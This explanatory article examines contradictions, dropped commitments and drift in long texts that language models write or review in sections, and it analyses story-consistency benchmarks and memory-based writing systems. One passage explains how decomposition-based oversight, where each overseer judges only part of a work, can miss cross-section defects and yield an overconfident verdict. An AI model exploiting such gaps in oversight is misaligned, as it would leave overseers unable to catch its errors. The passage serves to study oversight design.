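# Consistency between the sections of long documents that AI systems write or review in pieces

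## How long documents are written and reviewed in pieces

A language model produces text in small steps, predicting each one from the text before it. People now use these models to write and check documents much longer than a chat reply, such as research reports, novels and technical specifications. The software around the model often splits such a document into sections, uses separate calls to the model to write or read them, and then joins the results. The reader gets a single text in a single voice and usually can't tell how many calls went into it.

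Sections written or reviewed separately can each be fine on their own but incompatible with each other, and someone who reads only one of them has no reason to object.

### Why systems split the work

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* equates with roughly 555,000 words. Few reports come close to that length. The model can write much less in a single response, at most 128,000 tokens, or about 71,000 words at the same ratio. Any text it produces while reasoning counts toward that limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window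 of 1,050,000 tokens and the same output limit for that company's model.

Seventy thousand words is the length of a short novel, so length alone forces a split for books but not for most reports. This is a recent change. In *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the models of the time for texts of a fixed length, and the results fell well short once the request passed about 1,000 words. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports a higher threshold for story writing, with most models doing reasonably well below 10,000 tokens or 50 sections and falling short beyond that. But the models tested include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, which are old enough that the threshold is a poor guide to current models.

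The other reasons for splitting have held up better. Splitting saves time, since ten calls that write ten sections at once take about as long as the slowest call. It also keeps each call focused. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the text in the window grows, an effect known as context rot. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026), which describes a system for writing research reports, identifies the same problem in agents that accumulate search results in one window. The clutter dilutes the useful evidence and may lead to logical inconsistencies and misplaced citations in the final report. Splitting may therefore prevent some inconsistencies, and a contradiction in a split document isn't necessarily caused by the split. Splitting can also cost less, because OpenAI doubles the input price of a request and raises its output price by half once the prompt exceeds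 272,000 tokens.

A person reading 250 words a minute needs nearly five hours to read 71,000 words once, without checking anything. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that human overseers must evaluate longer and more complex outputs with every new generation of models. When models do the reviewing, there may still be no single reader of the whole text. Fukui (2026) describes in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* review systems in which a controller gives sections to separate worker agents, then combines their findings into one confident report. According to Fukui, this is increasingly the default in commercial products, and users mostly don't know it is happening.

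### Four ways of writing

Take a report with eight sections and ask what the writer of section 5 has in view.

When a model writing the report in a single pass reaches section 5, it has the request, the source material and the full text of sections 1 to 4. Sections 6 to 8 don't exist yet, so it may not keep the promises it makes about them. It also doesn't normally go back, so if the work on section 7 turns up something that undermines section 2, section 2 stays as it was. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CogGen*, regard this rigidity as the main weakness of existing report-writing systems. Even when the earlier text is in the context window, the model may not use it well. Singh (2026), in *RH-RAG*, attributes drift, repetition and contradictory later sections to ordinary single-pass generation, at least with the small models that an organisation can run on its own hardware. Single-pass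 writing is therefore a baseline for comparison that can produce the same faults as the alternatives.

A second method writes the sections in order but replaces the earlier text with a summary. Singh's system is a clean example. Its writer produces section $i$ as

$$S_i = \text{Writer}(O_i, R_i, L_{i-1}, G_{i-1})$$

where $O_i$ is the outline entry for the section, $R_i$ is a handful of passages from the source documents, $L_{i-1}$ is a summary of the previous section in one or two sentences, and $G_{i-1}$ is a running summary of everything so far. The writer of section 5 never has the wording of section 2. It has whatever the summariser kept, after two further updates. If section 2 fixed a figure in passing and the summary lost it, the writer must find the figure again in the sources or make one up.

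Singh adds a checker that breaks each finished section into separate claims and compares them with the source documents. If the sources support fewer than 80% of the claims, the section goes back for revision, up to three times. This is a sensible guard against invented claims, but the checker never compares sections with each other. If two source passages disagree, two sections could each follow a different one and both pass.

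Under the third method, several calls write the sections in parallel from an outline. The writer of section 5 doesn't have the other sections in any form, because they are still being written, so its only information about them comes from the plan. Systems differ in how much of the plan they give each writer. In Tian and colleagues' system, each writer can read the whole outline and a shared store of evidence, but can't change the outline. The writers in *SearchArt* get only the original request, the outline of their own chapter and the evidence filtered for it. *Nomad* (2026) gives each section writer a "throughline", a statement of how the section advances the report's overall argument and connects to its neighbours. This is meant to prevent a report that is "locally coherent but globally meandering". Some plans go further and act as a shared specification that fixes scope, facts and responsibilities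 before writing starts.

The fourth method adds a global edit to the third. The section writers still work without seeing the whole draft, but one reader then gets the assembled version. In *SearchArt*, this reader goes through all the chapters, works on their logical cohesion, makes the style consistent and polishes the text. Tian and colleagues have their reviewer collect the conflicts between sections and send them back to the planner, which revises the outline for another round of writing. They don't let section writers fix conflicts themselves because this can cause a failure they call contextual oscillation. If a writer changes section 1 to fit a discovery in section 5, section 5 may also need changing because it was based on the old section 1, and that change may require another change to section 1. A writer who sees only part of the draft can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

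A global edit brings back some of the problems that splitting the document avoided. The full text has to fit in one context window, where it is subject to context rot, and an editor that rewrites the whole document in one response runs into the output limit. An editor that has the drafts but not the evidence behind them can also notice that two figures conflict and make them agree without knowing which one was right.

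### Contradiction, dropped commitment and drift

Suppose the eight-section report is a feasibility study for a new ferry line. The boat has 120 seats in Section 2, but the revenue for a full crossing in Section 7 is based on 180 seats. This is a *contradiction*, which means two passages about the same thing cannot both be true.

Section 1 of the study also says the report will compare the ferry with a new bus route, but no later section mentions buses. This is a *dropped commitment*, something an early section promises, sets up or is instructed to deliver but no later section provides.

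The third kind is *drift*, a gradual change in terms, style, emphasis or assumptions without any single clash. Section 1 discusses the ferry mainly as transport for commuters. Section 4 gives equal space to commuters and weekend visitors, and section 8 is almost entirely about tourists. Every sentence may be true, but the report has drifted away from the city's question, which was about commuting.

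By contrast, anyone who reads section 5 can find its mistake: it adds costs of 3 million and 4 million and gets 8 million. Such errors are local. As Fukui puts it, a typo, a miscalculation or a clause that is wrong on its own terms sits inside a span that some worker received. A cross-section defect lies in the relation between two distant sections, each of which is acceptable when read alone. The practical test is to give someone only that section and ask whether anything in it needs correcting. For section 2 of the ferry study, the answer is no.

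Contradictions fit that definition best. The other two kinds often spread over more than two sections, which affects who can notice them. Someone who has sections 2 and 7 has enough information to catch the contradiction about seats. To confirm that the bus comparison is missing, someone has to know it was promised and then read the rest of the document, because no single passage can show that it was left out. Drift may be hard to see between neighbouring sections even when it is obvious between the first and the last.

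Published measures don't always separate the kinds of inconsistency. *ReportLogic* (2026), a method for grading research reports, has one criterion for internal consistency, which covers conflicting ratios, self-contradictions and "shifting definitions". A single criterion is reasonable for grading but doesn't help find the cause of an inconsistency. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) comes closer to isolating dropped commitments. Its test compares each chapter of a generated book with the plan for that chapter and scores how much of the planned content appears. The average score is 65.4% at chapter 2, and later chapters score between 37.2% and 65.5%, generally declining. A reader who had only the chapter would miss these omissions. The score doesn't show whether a later chapter supplied the missing material, so it probably counts some delayed content as dropped.

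### How many pairs a divided reading covers

In a document with $n$ sections, each section forms a pair with $n-1$ others. Counting this way counts every pair twice, so the number of different pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Fukui gives an example of an eight-section document partitioned among five reviewers, who receive sections 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6 and 7–8. Only three of the 28 pairs of sections (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 7 and 8) go to a single reviewer. No reviewer sees both sections of the other 25 pairs (89%). One of these pairs is sections 2 and 7, which clash in the ferry study.

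Larger shares help, but even two reviewers who each take half the document leave more than half of the pairs of sections uncovered, however long the document is. In an eight-section document, each covers six pairs, for a total of 12 out of 28. With shares of two sections, the coverage is $1/(n-1)$ for a document of $n$ sections, so it shrinks as documents grow. In a 40-section document, twenty reviewers with two neighbouring sections each cover 20 of the 780 pairs.

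Giving reviewers overlapping shares can ensure that at least one of them reads each pair of sections together, but it takes more reading. If the eight sections are divided into four blocks of two and each reviewer gets a different combination of two blocks, six reviewers cover all 28 pairs. Each section is then read three times, which raises the total reading from eight sections to 24. Even then, no reviewer reads the whole report, and all six could still overlook the missing bus comparison.

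These numbers count the places where a contradiction could occur and don't predict how many contradictions there are. Most pairs of sections in a real report have little to do with each other, and closely related sections are often adjacent. When they are, a partition that keeps neighbours together does better than three in 28 suggests. It could do worse if the important dependencies run from the definitions at the front to the conclusions at the back.

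### Overseers who each judge a part

The same arithmetic applies to some proposals for supervising AI. In decomposition-based oversight, work too large for one overseer is split into parts that limited overseers can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting hard-to-supervise tasks into easier subtasks among the ways to train AI systems on work that people can't reliably grade. A related idea, factored cognition, is that hard thinking can consist of many small, mostly independent steps. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a session from a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the central hypothesis as the possibility of solving difficult problems with contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture", and leaves open whether it is true. Cross-section defects give a reason to doubt this. In the ferry study, every overseer could judge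 their own part honestly, carefully and correctly, and the combined verdict that the report is sound would still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety research, where individually correct results can still add up to an overconfident assessment. Any such scheme has to combine the partial judgements at some step, and whether it catches these conflicts depends largely on whether enough information reaches that step to reveal them.

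### Creating defects and missing them

Writing a document in pieces may create defects across sections that a single writer would have avoided, and reviewing it in pieces may miss defects that a single reader would have caught. Either could be true without the other. Eight writers working in parallel from a good plan might avoid contradictions that a single author could make over 300 pages.

Writing and reviewing also need different experiments. To study writing, researchers have to generate documents by different methods and count the faults in each. To study reviewing, they can insert contradictions into a document and measure the detection rate, which is the share of those contradictions that the reviewer reports. Such an experiment can show that reviewing in pieces catches few contradictions, but it can't show how common they are in practice, because the researchers put them there.

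The number of defects that reach the reader depends on how many the draft contains and what share of them review catches. If a draft has $D$ defects and review catches a share $r$ of them, $D(1-r)$ remain once the caught ones are repaired. Ten defects and a detection rate of 90% leave one, while two defects and a rate of 10% leave nearly two, so a draft that starts with fewer defects can end up with more. The two factors may not be independent. If parallel writing does produce contradictions, they will tend to fall between sections by different writers, and a review that divides the document the same way sends those sections to different reviewers.

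## How often models contradict themselves in long stories

Fiction is convenient for counting contradictions because the story itself contains all the evidence. If a character has blue eyes in chapter 1 and green eyes in chapter 6, a reader only has to compare the two passages, whereas checking a population figure in a report requires an outside source.

The most detailed count comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*. They built ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 story prompts, and collected stories from 33 models and writing systems. Most of these systems write each story in a single pass, so the results mainly provide a baseline for methods that write in pieces.

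### What the benchmark counts

OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, rewrote stories and writing requests from seven public collections as prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of the 2,000 prompts, 751 give only a minimal plot, 432 give an opening to continue, 422 give a fairly complete outline, and 395 specify the beginning and the ending. One prompt is for a story about a dog that has to give up table scraps because of chronic pancreatitis, with a scene at the vet's office and a tense overnight crisis.

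Li and colleagues sort errors into five categories (timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style) with 19 subtypes. Most of the subtypes are plain contradictions, such as conflicting dates or a character who has forgotten someone she knows. In one story, a label dates the donation of a box of books to 1983, but a character later places the donation in her middle-school years, in the late 1970s. The subtype "abandoned plot elements" is a dropped commitment, and the style subtypes resemble drift, so the total mixes all three kinds of defect.

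The checker is also o4-mini, and it works in four stages. It first scans the story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that might conflict. It then compares these passages in pairs and classifies each pair as consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records the quotations, their positions and the reasoning. Last, it puts the results into a fixed format so that a program can count them. If the first stage skips a passage, the later stages can't detect contradictions that involve it.

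Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the benchmark reports error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words. For story $i$ with $e_i$ errors and $w_i$ words, this is

$$\text{density}_i = \frac{e_i}{w_i/10{,}000}$$

and a model's score is the average over its stories. Suppose a model writes five stories of 8,000, 10,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 800 words, with 2, 3, 1, 0 and 0 errors. The densities are 2.5, 3, 1.67, 0 and 0, and the average is 1.43. Li and colleagues use the same five stories as their example but divide the six errors by the 32,800 words in total, which gives 1.83 and doesn't match their own formula. The choice matters because averaging gives a very short story as much weight as a long one. A single error in the 800-word story would give it a density of 12.5 and raise the model's average by 2.5.

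According to *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which uses the official checker, $e_i$ counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur at least once in a story, rather than the total number of contradictions. Ten mismatched eye colours in one story count as one error, and no story can have more than 19 errors.

### The 2025 results

| System | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words per story | Errors per story |
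|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning (August 2025) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first half of 2025) | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| SuperWriter (multi-step) | 0.674 | 6,036 | 0.38 |
| DOME (multi-step) | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |

An appendix to the paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a slightly different score, 0.302, and attaches 0.305 to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

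GPT-5's score amounts to about one reported error in every eleven stories. GPT-4o had the same number of errors per story, but its stories averaged only 1,241 words, so its error density was six times as high. Across the board, models made the most errors in factual details and timelines. Prompts with only a minimal plot usually produced more errors than the other types, perhaps because the model has to invent more of the facts it must keep consistent.

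SuperWriter and DOME both build a story in several steps. DOME writes from an outline that it updates along the way and stores facts in a database of entities and relations. Both did worse than the three single-pass models in the table, but they ran on different underlying models, so this comparison can't show whether writing in pieces causes contradictions. The choice of model makes a large difference. Single-pass scores in the full results range from 0.113 to 3.664, a factor of more than 30. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to produce very long texts in one go, scored 0.669, almost the same as SuperWriter. Later studies have tested the effect of the method by keeping the model fixed and changing only how it writes.

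### Length, distance and uncertainty

Error counts grow roughly in line with story length. Li and colleagues report a correlation between the two of 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. If errors are proportional to length, a longer story has more errors in total but the same number per 10,000 words.

This is a little surprising, because twice as many sections make about four times as many pairs, and if each pair were equally likely to contradict each other, density would double. Most pairs are probably unrelated, as in reports, but the measurement could also miss some of the growth, because a subtype counts only once per story and a checker may overlook more as the text gets longer.

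In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used a language model to judge complete stories. It reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. Density therefore fell by half between the shortest and longest stories, which Wan and Chen attributed to the judge's failure to list every contradiction in such long texts. They then told the judge to read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. Counting every contradiction reported this way, stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote chapter by chapter from a running summary had a density of 9.2 at 10,000 words, 10.9 at 20,000 and 11.8 at 100,000. The increase after 20,000 words is small, and part of the earlier increase may come from the method, because in the shortest stories the judge also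 checks the opening chapter, which has nothing before it to contradict, while in the longer ones it checks only late chapters.

The positions of the errors are more relevant to documents written or reviewed in pieces. For seven subtypes of error, Li and colleagues measured how far into the story the original fact and the contradiction appear, and how far apart they are.

| Subtype | Fact | Contradiction | Average gap |
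|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Dates and seasons | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Characters' memories | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Quantities | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Narrative perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

In a 9,000-word story, a gap of 31% is about 2,800 words and a gap of 4.7% is about 420. If ten reviewers each took a tenth of the story, two contradictory statements about dates or geography would typically be about three shares apart, so no reviewer would have both, even with two neighbouring shares each. A sudden switch from "he" to "I" would often fall within a single share. These are averages, and in every row some contradictory statements are much closer together, but they suggest that most factual contradictions in fiction are cross-section defects once someone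 divides the text.

The paper also places most contradictions between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but among its own averages, only those for dates and quantities are in that range. Two points picked at random in a story would on average be at 33% and 67%. The reported contradictions come earlier and are closer together. Models may introduce most of their facts early and soon return to them, or the checker may miss more contradictions near the end. The positions alone don't show which explanation is right.

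Another measurement concerns the model's uncertainty while it writes. At each step a language model assigns probabilities $p_i$ to the possible next tokens, and their Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. In two Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, entropy averaged 1.28 bits in the erroneous passages, compared with 1.07 and 1.14 bits in the text as a whole. That is 19% and 12% higher. Li and colleagues suggest that high entropy could trigger a check during writing.

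The comparison doesn't establish that high entropy is a warning sign of contradictions, though such a sign would be useful. Entropy is probably high in correct statements of fact too, because names, dates and colours leave a writer many acceptable choices. A better baseline would be consistent passages about the same sorts of details.

Different kinds of error are only loosely related. Across all the stories, factual errors correlate at 0.304 with characterisation errors, 0.255 with world-building errors and 0.176 with timeline errors. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 9% of the variation ($0.304^2$), and some of that may reflect weak models making more errors of every kind. Style errors hardly correlate with the rest, with exceptions such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories, where style and factual errors correlate at 0.429. Checking names and dates generally reveals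 little about whether the style is consistent.

### Planted errors and the true rate

All these figures depend on what the checker catches. To test it, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted defects, 200 in each category. The checker caught 550 of the defects (55.0%). It made 622 reports in total, so 88.4% of its reports matched a planted defect. It caught 62.5% of the factual errors but only 35% of the style errors.

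Two professional web novelists reviewed the same stories. Human experts found 17.1% of the defects according to the paper's text, but its table gives an average of 13.9% for the two writers. The higher figure may be one writer's result. The checker found a much larger share of the defects than either figure.

The human writers, however, earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. If the stories were about as long as the same Qwen model's ordinary benchmark stories, which average 5,424 words, each writer had more than a million words to read. At 250 words a minute, that would take 36 hours a day for two days. They must have skimmed, so the result is very weak evidence of what a careful reader would find.

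The checker's two rates allow a rough correction. Multiplying the reported rate by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the detection rate adds back the missed errors:

$$\text{true rate} \approx \text{reported rate} \times \frac{0.884}{0.550} \approx 1.61 \times \text{reported rate}.$$

GPT-5 goes from 0.113 to 0.18 errors per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.520 to 0.84, and DOME from 1.033 to 1.66.

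This works only if both rates carry over from the planted stories to ordinary ones, and there is good reason to doubt that precision does. The planted stories contained five defects each on average, so correct reports easily outnumbered the rest. The 72 reports that matched no planted defect come to 0.36 per story. If the checker raised false alarms at that rate in ordinary stories too, false alarms alone would have given GPT-5's stories about four times as many reports as they had, and would account for nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.37 errors per story.

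So either ordinary stories produce fewer false alarms, or some of the 72 were genuine contradictions that nobody had planted. The second explanation is quite plausible. On the ordinary benchmark, the checker reports 0.27 errors per story for the Qwen model, so it would report 54 errors in 200 stories even if none were planted.

The detection rate for planted defects may not apply to accidental ones either. A planted defect tends to state a fact clearly and then clearly deny it, while spotting an accidental one may require the reader to work out a character's age from three separate remarks. If the checker caught only 20% of accidental contradictions at the same precision, the multiplier would be 4.4 instead of 1.61. The mix of errors also matters, because the checker would miss more errors from a model that mostly makes style errors. No correction of this sort recovers repeated errors within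 a subtype, because the score leaves them out by design.

Comparisons between models are safer, provided that the checker treats their stories alike.

### Results on newer models

Single-pass writing has continued to improve by the original kind of score. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 38 of the benchmark's prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself averaged 0.520 errors per 10,000 words, Claude Opus 4.7 0.199, GPT-5.4 0.193 and GPT-5.5 0.067. With only 38 stories, one error in one 10,000-word story adds 0.026 to the average, so GPT-5.5's score corresponds to two or three errors in total.

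Wan and Chen found much higher error densities with a different judge. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge single-pass stories of about 10,000 words and obtained densities of 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, again counting subtypes. The writing models can't explain the difference, because the original o4-mini checker gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only 0.66 at 12,000 words in a small test in *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Some of the gap may come from the prompts, since Wan and Chen used only the type with a minimal plot. But the judge and its instructions clearly matter a lot. In one of Wan and Chen's trials, the same judge made nearly three times as many reports on the same 20 stories once the instructions explicitly covered every chapter, and the share of correct reports barely changed. The earlier instructions had limited reports to errors that came after a marker,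 but the marker was missing.

Wan and Chen also planted 120 contradictions in stories of up to 100,000 words, and their judge detected all of them, including pairs about 101,000 words apart. A weaker judge's detection rate fell from 93% in the shorter stories to 53% in the longer ones. The original checker's 55% detection rate is therefore well below what newer models can achieve, at least with explicit contradictions.

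The newer judge has a different weakness, which is overcounting. It reported a contradiction of the tested type in a quarter of the control passages, which contained none, and filed each planted contradiction under an average of about four subtypes. Wan and Chen regard the subtype count as the more conservative measure, but it still counts one contradiction filed under four subtypes as four errors.

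The absolute rate is therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten. It is reasonable to say that recent models still contradict themselves in stories of this length, and that the best ones do so much less often than most models of 2025. A precise figure such as 0.113 is meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same checker.

Newer studies compare the same model writing in different ways, a comparison that was missing in 2025. In Wan and Chen's experiment, where lower scores are better, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 6.2 in a single pass and 6.0 when it wrote chapter by chapter from an outline and a running summary. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4 and 4.6. Only the chapter-by-chapter writer had an outline, so any improvement may come from planning. DOME did worse than a single pass with both models, scoring 9.6 with DeepSeek and 6.9 with GPT-5.6 Luna, but it was tested on only 20 of the 100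 prompts.

Ma and colleagues ran four existing multi-step writing systems on each of four models, and all 16 combinations scored worse than the same model writing in a single pass. With GPT-5.5, these systems scored between 0.84 and 7.15, compared with 0.067 for the single pass (lower is better). The researchers' own system, MUSE, writes each scene in a fresh session from plans, character notes and the end of the previous scene. It also did worse than the single pass with GPT-5.5, scoring 2.117, but came close to it with Claude Opus 4.7 (0.245 against 0.199).

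These systems do more than divide the text. Some assign characters or production roles to separate model calls, and a busier plot may create more facts to contradict. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of splitting, but they show that an elaborate process can make a consistent model much less consistent. At 10,000 words, which current models can write in one response, writing in chapters brings at best a modest improvement, when each writer gets an outline and a decent summary.

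## Keeping a written record of facts and promises

A running summary of the earlier sections can permanently lose a detail. One remedy is to keep a separate record of what the text has established and check each new passage against that record. Television writers have long kept a "series bible" for the same reason.

For the ferry study, such a record might contain "the boat has 120 seats (section 2)" and "compare the ferry with a new bus route (promised in section 1, still open)". Later sections only have to avoid contradicting the seat count, but one of them has to include the comparison. The promise isn't broken until the last chance to include it has passed.

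### Set-ups, triggers and payoffs

In fiction, a dropped commitment is often an object or event that the story highlights but never returns to. Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, propose recording each commitment as a triple $(F, T, P)$ of foreshadow, trigger and payoff. Their example comes from *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The foreshadow, or set-up, is the disappearance of one of Sir Henry Baskerville's boots from his London hotel room for no apparent reason. The trigger is the discovery that there is a hound and that the villain, Stapleton, needs something with Sir Henry's scent on it. The payoff is the explanation that the thief took the boot to set the hound on Sir Henry.

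The trigger in the record controls when the model explains the boot. Without a trigger, the model might explain it just two pages later and spoil the mystery.

The system keeps all open triples in a pool $C_t$ and repeats three steps as it writes. It first compares the story so far, $X_t$, with each trigger and selects the triples whose triggers have occurred:

$$S_t = \{f \in C_t \mid \text{codify}(X_t, f) = \text{True}\}.$$

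It then generates the next passage $y$ with the payoffs of the selected triples in the prompt as explicit requirements, so that $y \sim p_\theta(y \mid X_t, S_t)$. Finally, it removes the triples whose payoffs appear in the new passage from the pool and adds triples for any new set-ups. The triples left in the pool at the end of the story are its unfulfilled commitments.

Yun and colleagues tested parts of this loop on 629 set-ups and payoffs from summaries of 148 books. In the first test, they cut off each summary just before the payoff and had a model write the next sentence. A judge model gave the sentence 1 point if it entailed the real payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.569 with an ordinary prompt and 0.911 with the new method, and Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose from 0.657 to 0.940.

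This is much weaker evidence than it looks. The method puts the expected payoff into the prompt, and the judge then checks whether the output contains it, but the ordinary prompt doesn't mention it. A writer who resolved the mystery in another reasonable way, say with a confession from a hotel porter, would get 0.5 or 0 points, and a writer who produced only neutral sentences would average 0.5, not far below the baseline. The test does show that models mostly write what the prompt tells them to, since an average of 0.911 means that between 82% and 91% of the sentences delivered the payoff. A fairer baseline prompt would include the same payoff, stated in a plain sentence.

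This objection matters less for a report. The writer of section 7 is allowed to know what section 1 promised, and the record exists to put that promise into the prompt.

In the second test, the model reads a summary one sentence at a time and must identify when the payoff occurs, to within three sentences and without revising its answer. The baseline is better in this test because the baseline model also gets the open commitments, though in ordinary language and without enforced triggers.

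| Model | Payoffs detected with a plain list | Payoffs detected with triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.0% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 4.5% | 10.8% |

Most of the errors were premature announcements, which fell from 235 to 166 for GPT-4.1-mini. The small models gained little. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did equally well, at 19.6%, with a simpler method that puts earlier sentences resembling the set-up back into the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model had scored 0.781 in the first test, where the researchers supplied the timing, so it could often write a payoff on request but rarely recognised when one was due. A record is of little use to a model with that weakness. These models are old and mostly tiny, and current ones would probably do much better.

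Yun and colleagues also report that noticing a payoff doesn't guarantee an appropriate continuation. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.453 for continuation with the plain list and 0.647 with triples. But continuation scores are below detection rates for every model and method, which suggests that undetected payoffs count as zero. If so, the model followed through on 78% of the payoffs it detected with the list and 93% with triples, and most of the shortfall in its scores comes from payoffs it didn't detect.

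Both tests are easier than real writing because they use summaries. A summary of a novel leaves out most of the details that lead nowhere, so a detail that remains is probably important. Half of the payoffs also come within 13 sentences of the set-up. The researchers kept only complete pairs of set-up and payoff, so the data contain no dropped commitments. The experiments also don't run the whole loop on a new story. We don't yet know whether the method reduces dropped commitments in finished stories.

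### Checking each scene against the story so far

ConWriter, a system from August 2026 by Li and colleagues (not the team behind ConStory-Bench), keeps a broader record. Its memory has two parts. The static part holds what should stay the same throughout the story, namely the premise, the rules of its world, the characters' attributes, the style and the user's instructions. The dynamic part holds events, the current state of people and objects, relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot threads. Before each scene, the system retrieves a limited selection of entries that seem relevant.

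It then derives three types of constraints. Suppose Mara opens a locked cellar in the next scene. The preconditions might be that she has the key and that the cellar is still locked. The postconditions are the changes the scene must bring about, such as Mara finding the letters. The forbidden changes might include any line spoken by her brother, who died in scene 3. If the memory doesn't support the preconditions, the system shouldn't request the scene.

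After the model has drafted the scene, the system adds up the violations:

$$V_t = V_{\text{Pre}} + V_{\text{Post}} + V_{\text{Forbid}} + V_{\text{Facet}}.$$

The last term covers broader checks of the timeline, characters, facts, common sense and style. A draft passes only if $V_t = 0$. Otherwise the model rewrites the offending sentences and the system checks the scene again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Only accepted scenes can change the memory. Despite the formal notation, a reader, in practice a language model, has to judge whether a paragraph satisfies "Mara has the key".

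If a scene never passes, the published algorithm leaves it out of the story and moves on to the next one. This protects the memory but could drop a commitment, since the system plans all the scenes before it starts writing.

ConWriter also uses the model's uncertainty about each token to estimate which sentences are risky. If the model's provider doesn't return token probabilities, ConWriter uses varied vocabulary and dense punctuation as a substitute. It uses these measures only to direct extra checking and repair, not to decide whether a sentence is wrong.

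Li and colleagues compared ConWriter with direct generation and with DOME on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, using the benchmark's original checker. Each story had to reach a minimum length. The scores are errors per 10,000 words.

| Model | Method | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Direct | 0.166 | 0.411 | 0.330 |
| | DOME | 0.855 | 0.471 | 0.327 |
| | ConWriter | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.163 |
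| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Direct | 1.066 | 0.642 | 0.660 |
| | DOME | 0.697 | 0.357 | 0.739 |
| | ConWriter | 0.134 | 0.297 | 0.326 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Direct | 0.000 | 0.253 | 0.079 |
| | DOME | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.042 |
| | ConWriter | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

ConWriter at least halved the error density wherever direct generation had any errors, but the scores are based on very few errors. The density formula implies that, with Qwen3.5-Plus in the 3,000-word setting, direct generation and ConWriter each produced one error in 20 stories. The reported 79% improvement comes entirely from length, because ConWriter's error was in a story of about 14,000 words.

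DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words gives a better comparison because the two methods' stories were almost equally long. Errors fell from 16 to 8 with ConWriter, and six of the eight avoided errors were in the five stories with only a minimal plot. If the two methods were equally good and the errors independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Every other comparison also favors ConWriter or is a tie, so it probably does reduce contradictions with these models, but the reported percentages are far too precise for such small counts.

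The ablations, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, have the same problem. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words, the error density rose from 0.134 to 0.750 without the dynamic memory, to 0.684 without the validation and to 0.546 without the uncertainty monitor. The ranking of the components isn't reliable, because the full system made only one error and the reduced versions wrote about twice as many words, a surprising effect of switching off just an uncertainty monitor. It is at least plausible that a record without checks and checks without an up-to-date record are both much worse than the combination.

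ConWriter also uses more tokens than direct generation. On five continuation prompts, it used about 3 times as many per story with Qwen3.5-Plus, 8 times as many with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times as many with GPT-5.4-nano. Direct generation wasn't strictly a single pass either, since it took between 10 and 27 calls per story, presumably to reach the required length. No baseline used a similar number of tokens on a global edit of the finished story, which would be the obvious competitor.

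With GPT-5, ConWriter worked at 3,000 words but didn't reliably finish at 6,000 or 12,000. After repeated corrections, the model either left the errors in place or fixed them and missed the required length. Li and colleagues left those runs out of their results, so their claim that ConWriter never does worse than direct generation applies only to the combinations that finished. Even without ConWriter, GPT-5 made few errors at those lengths.

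### A text in which a computer checks every reference

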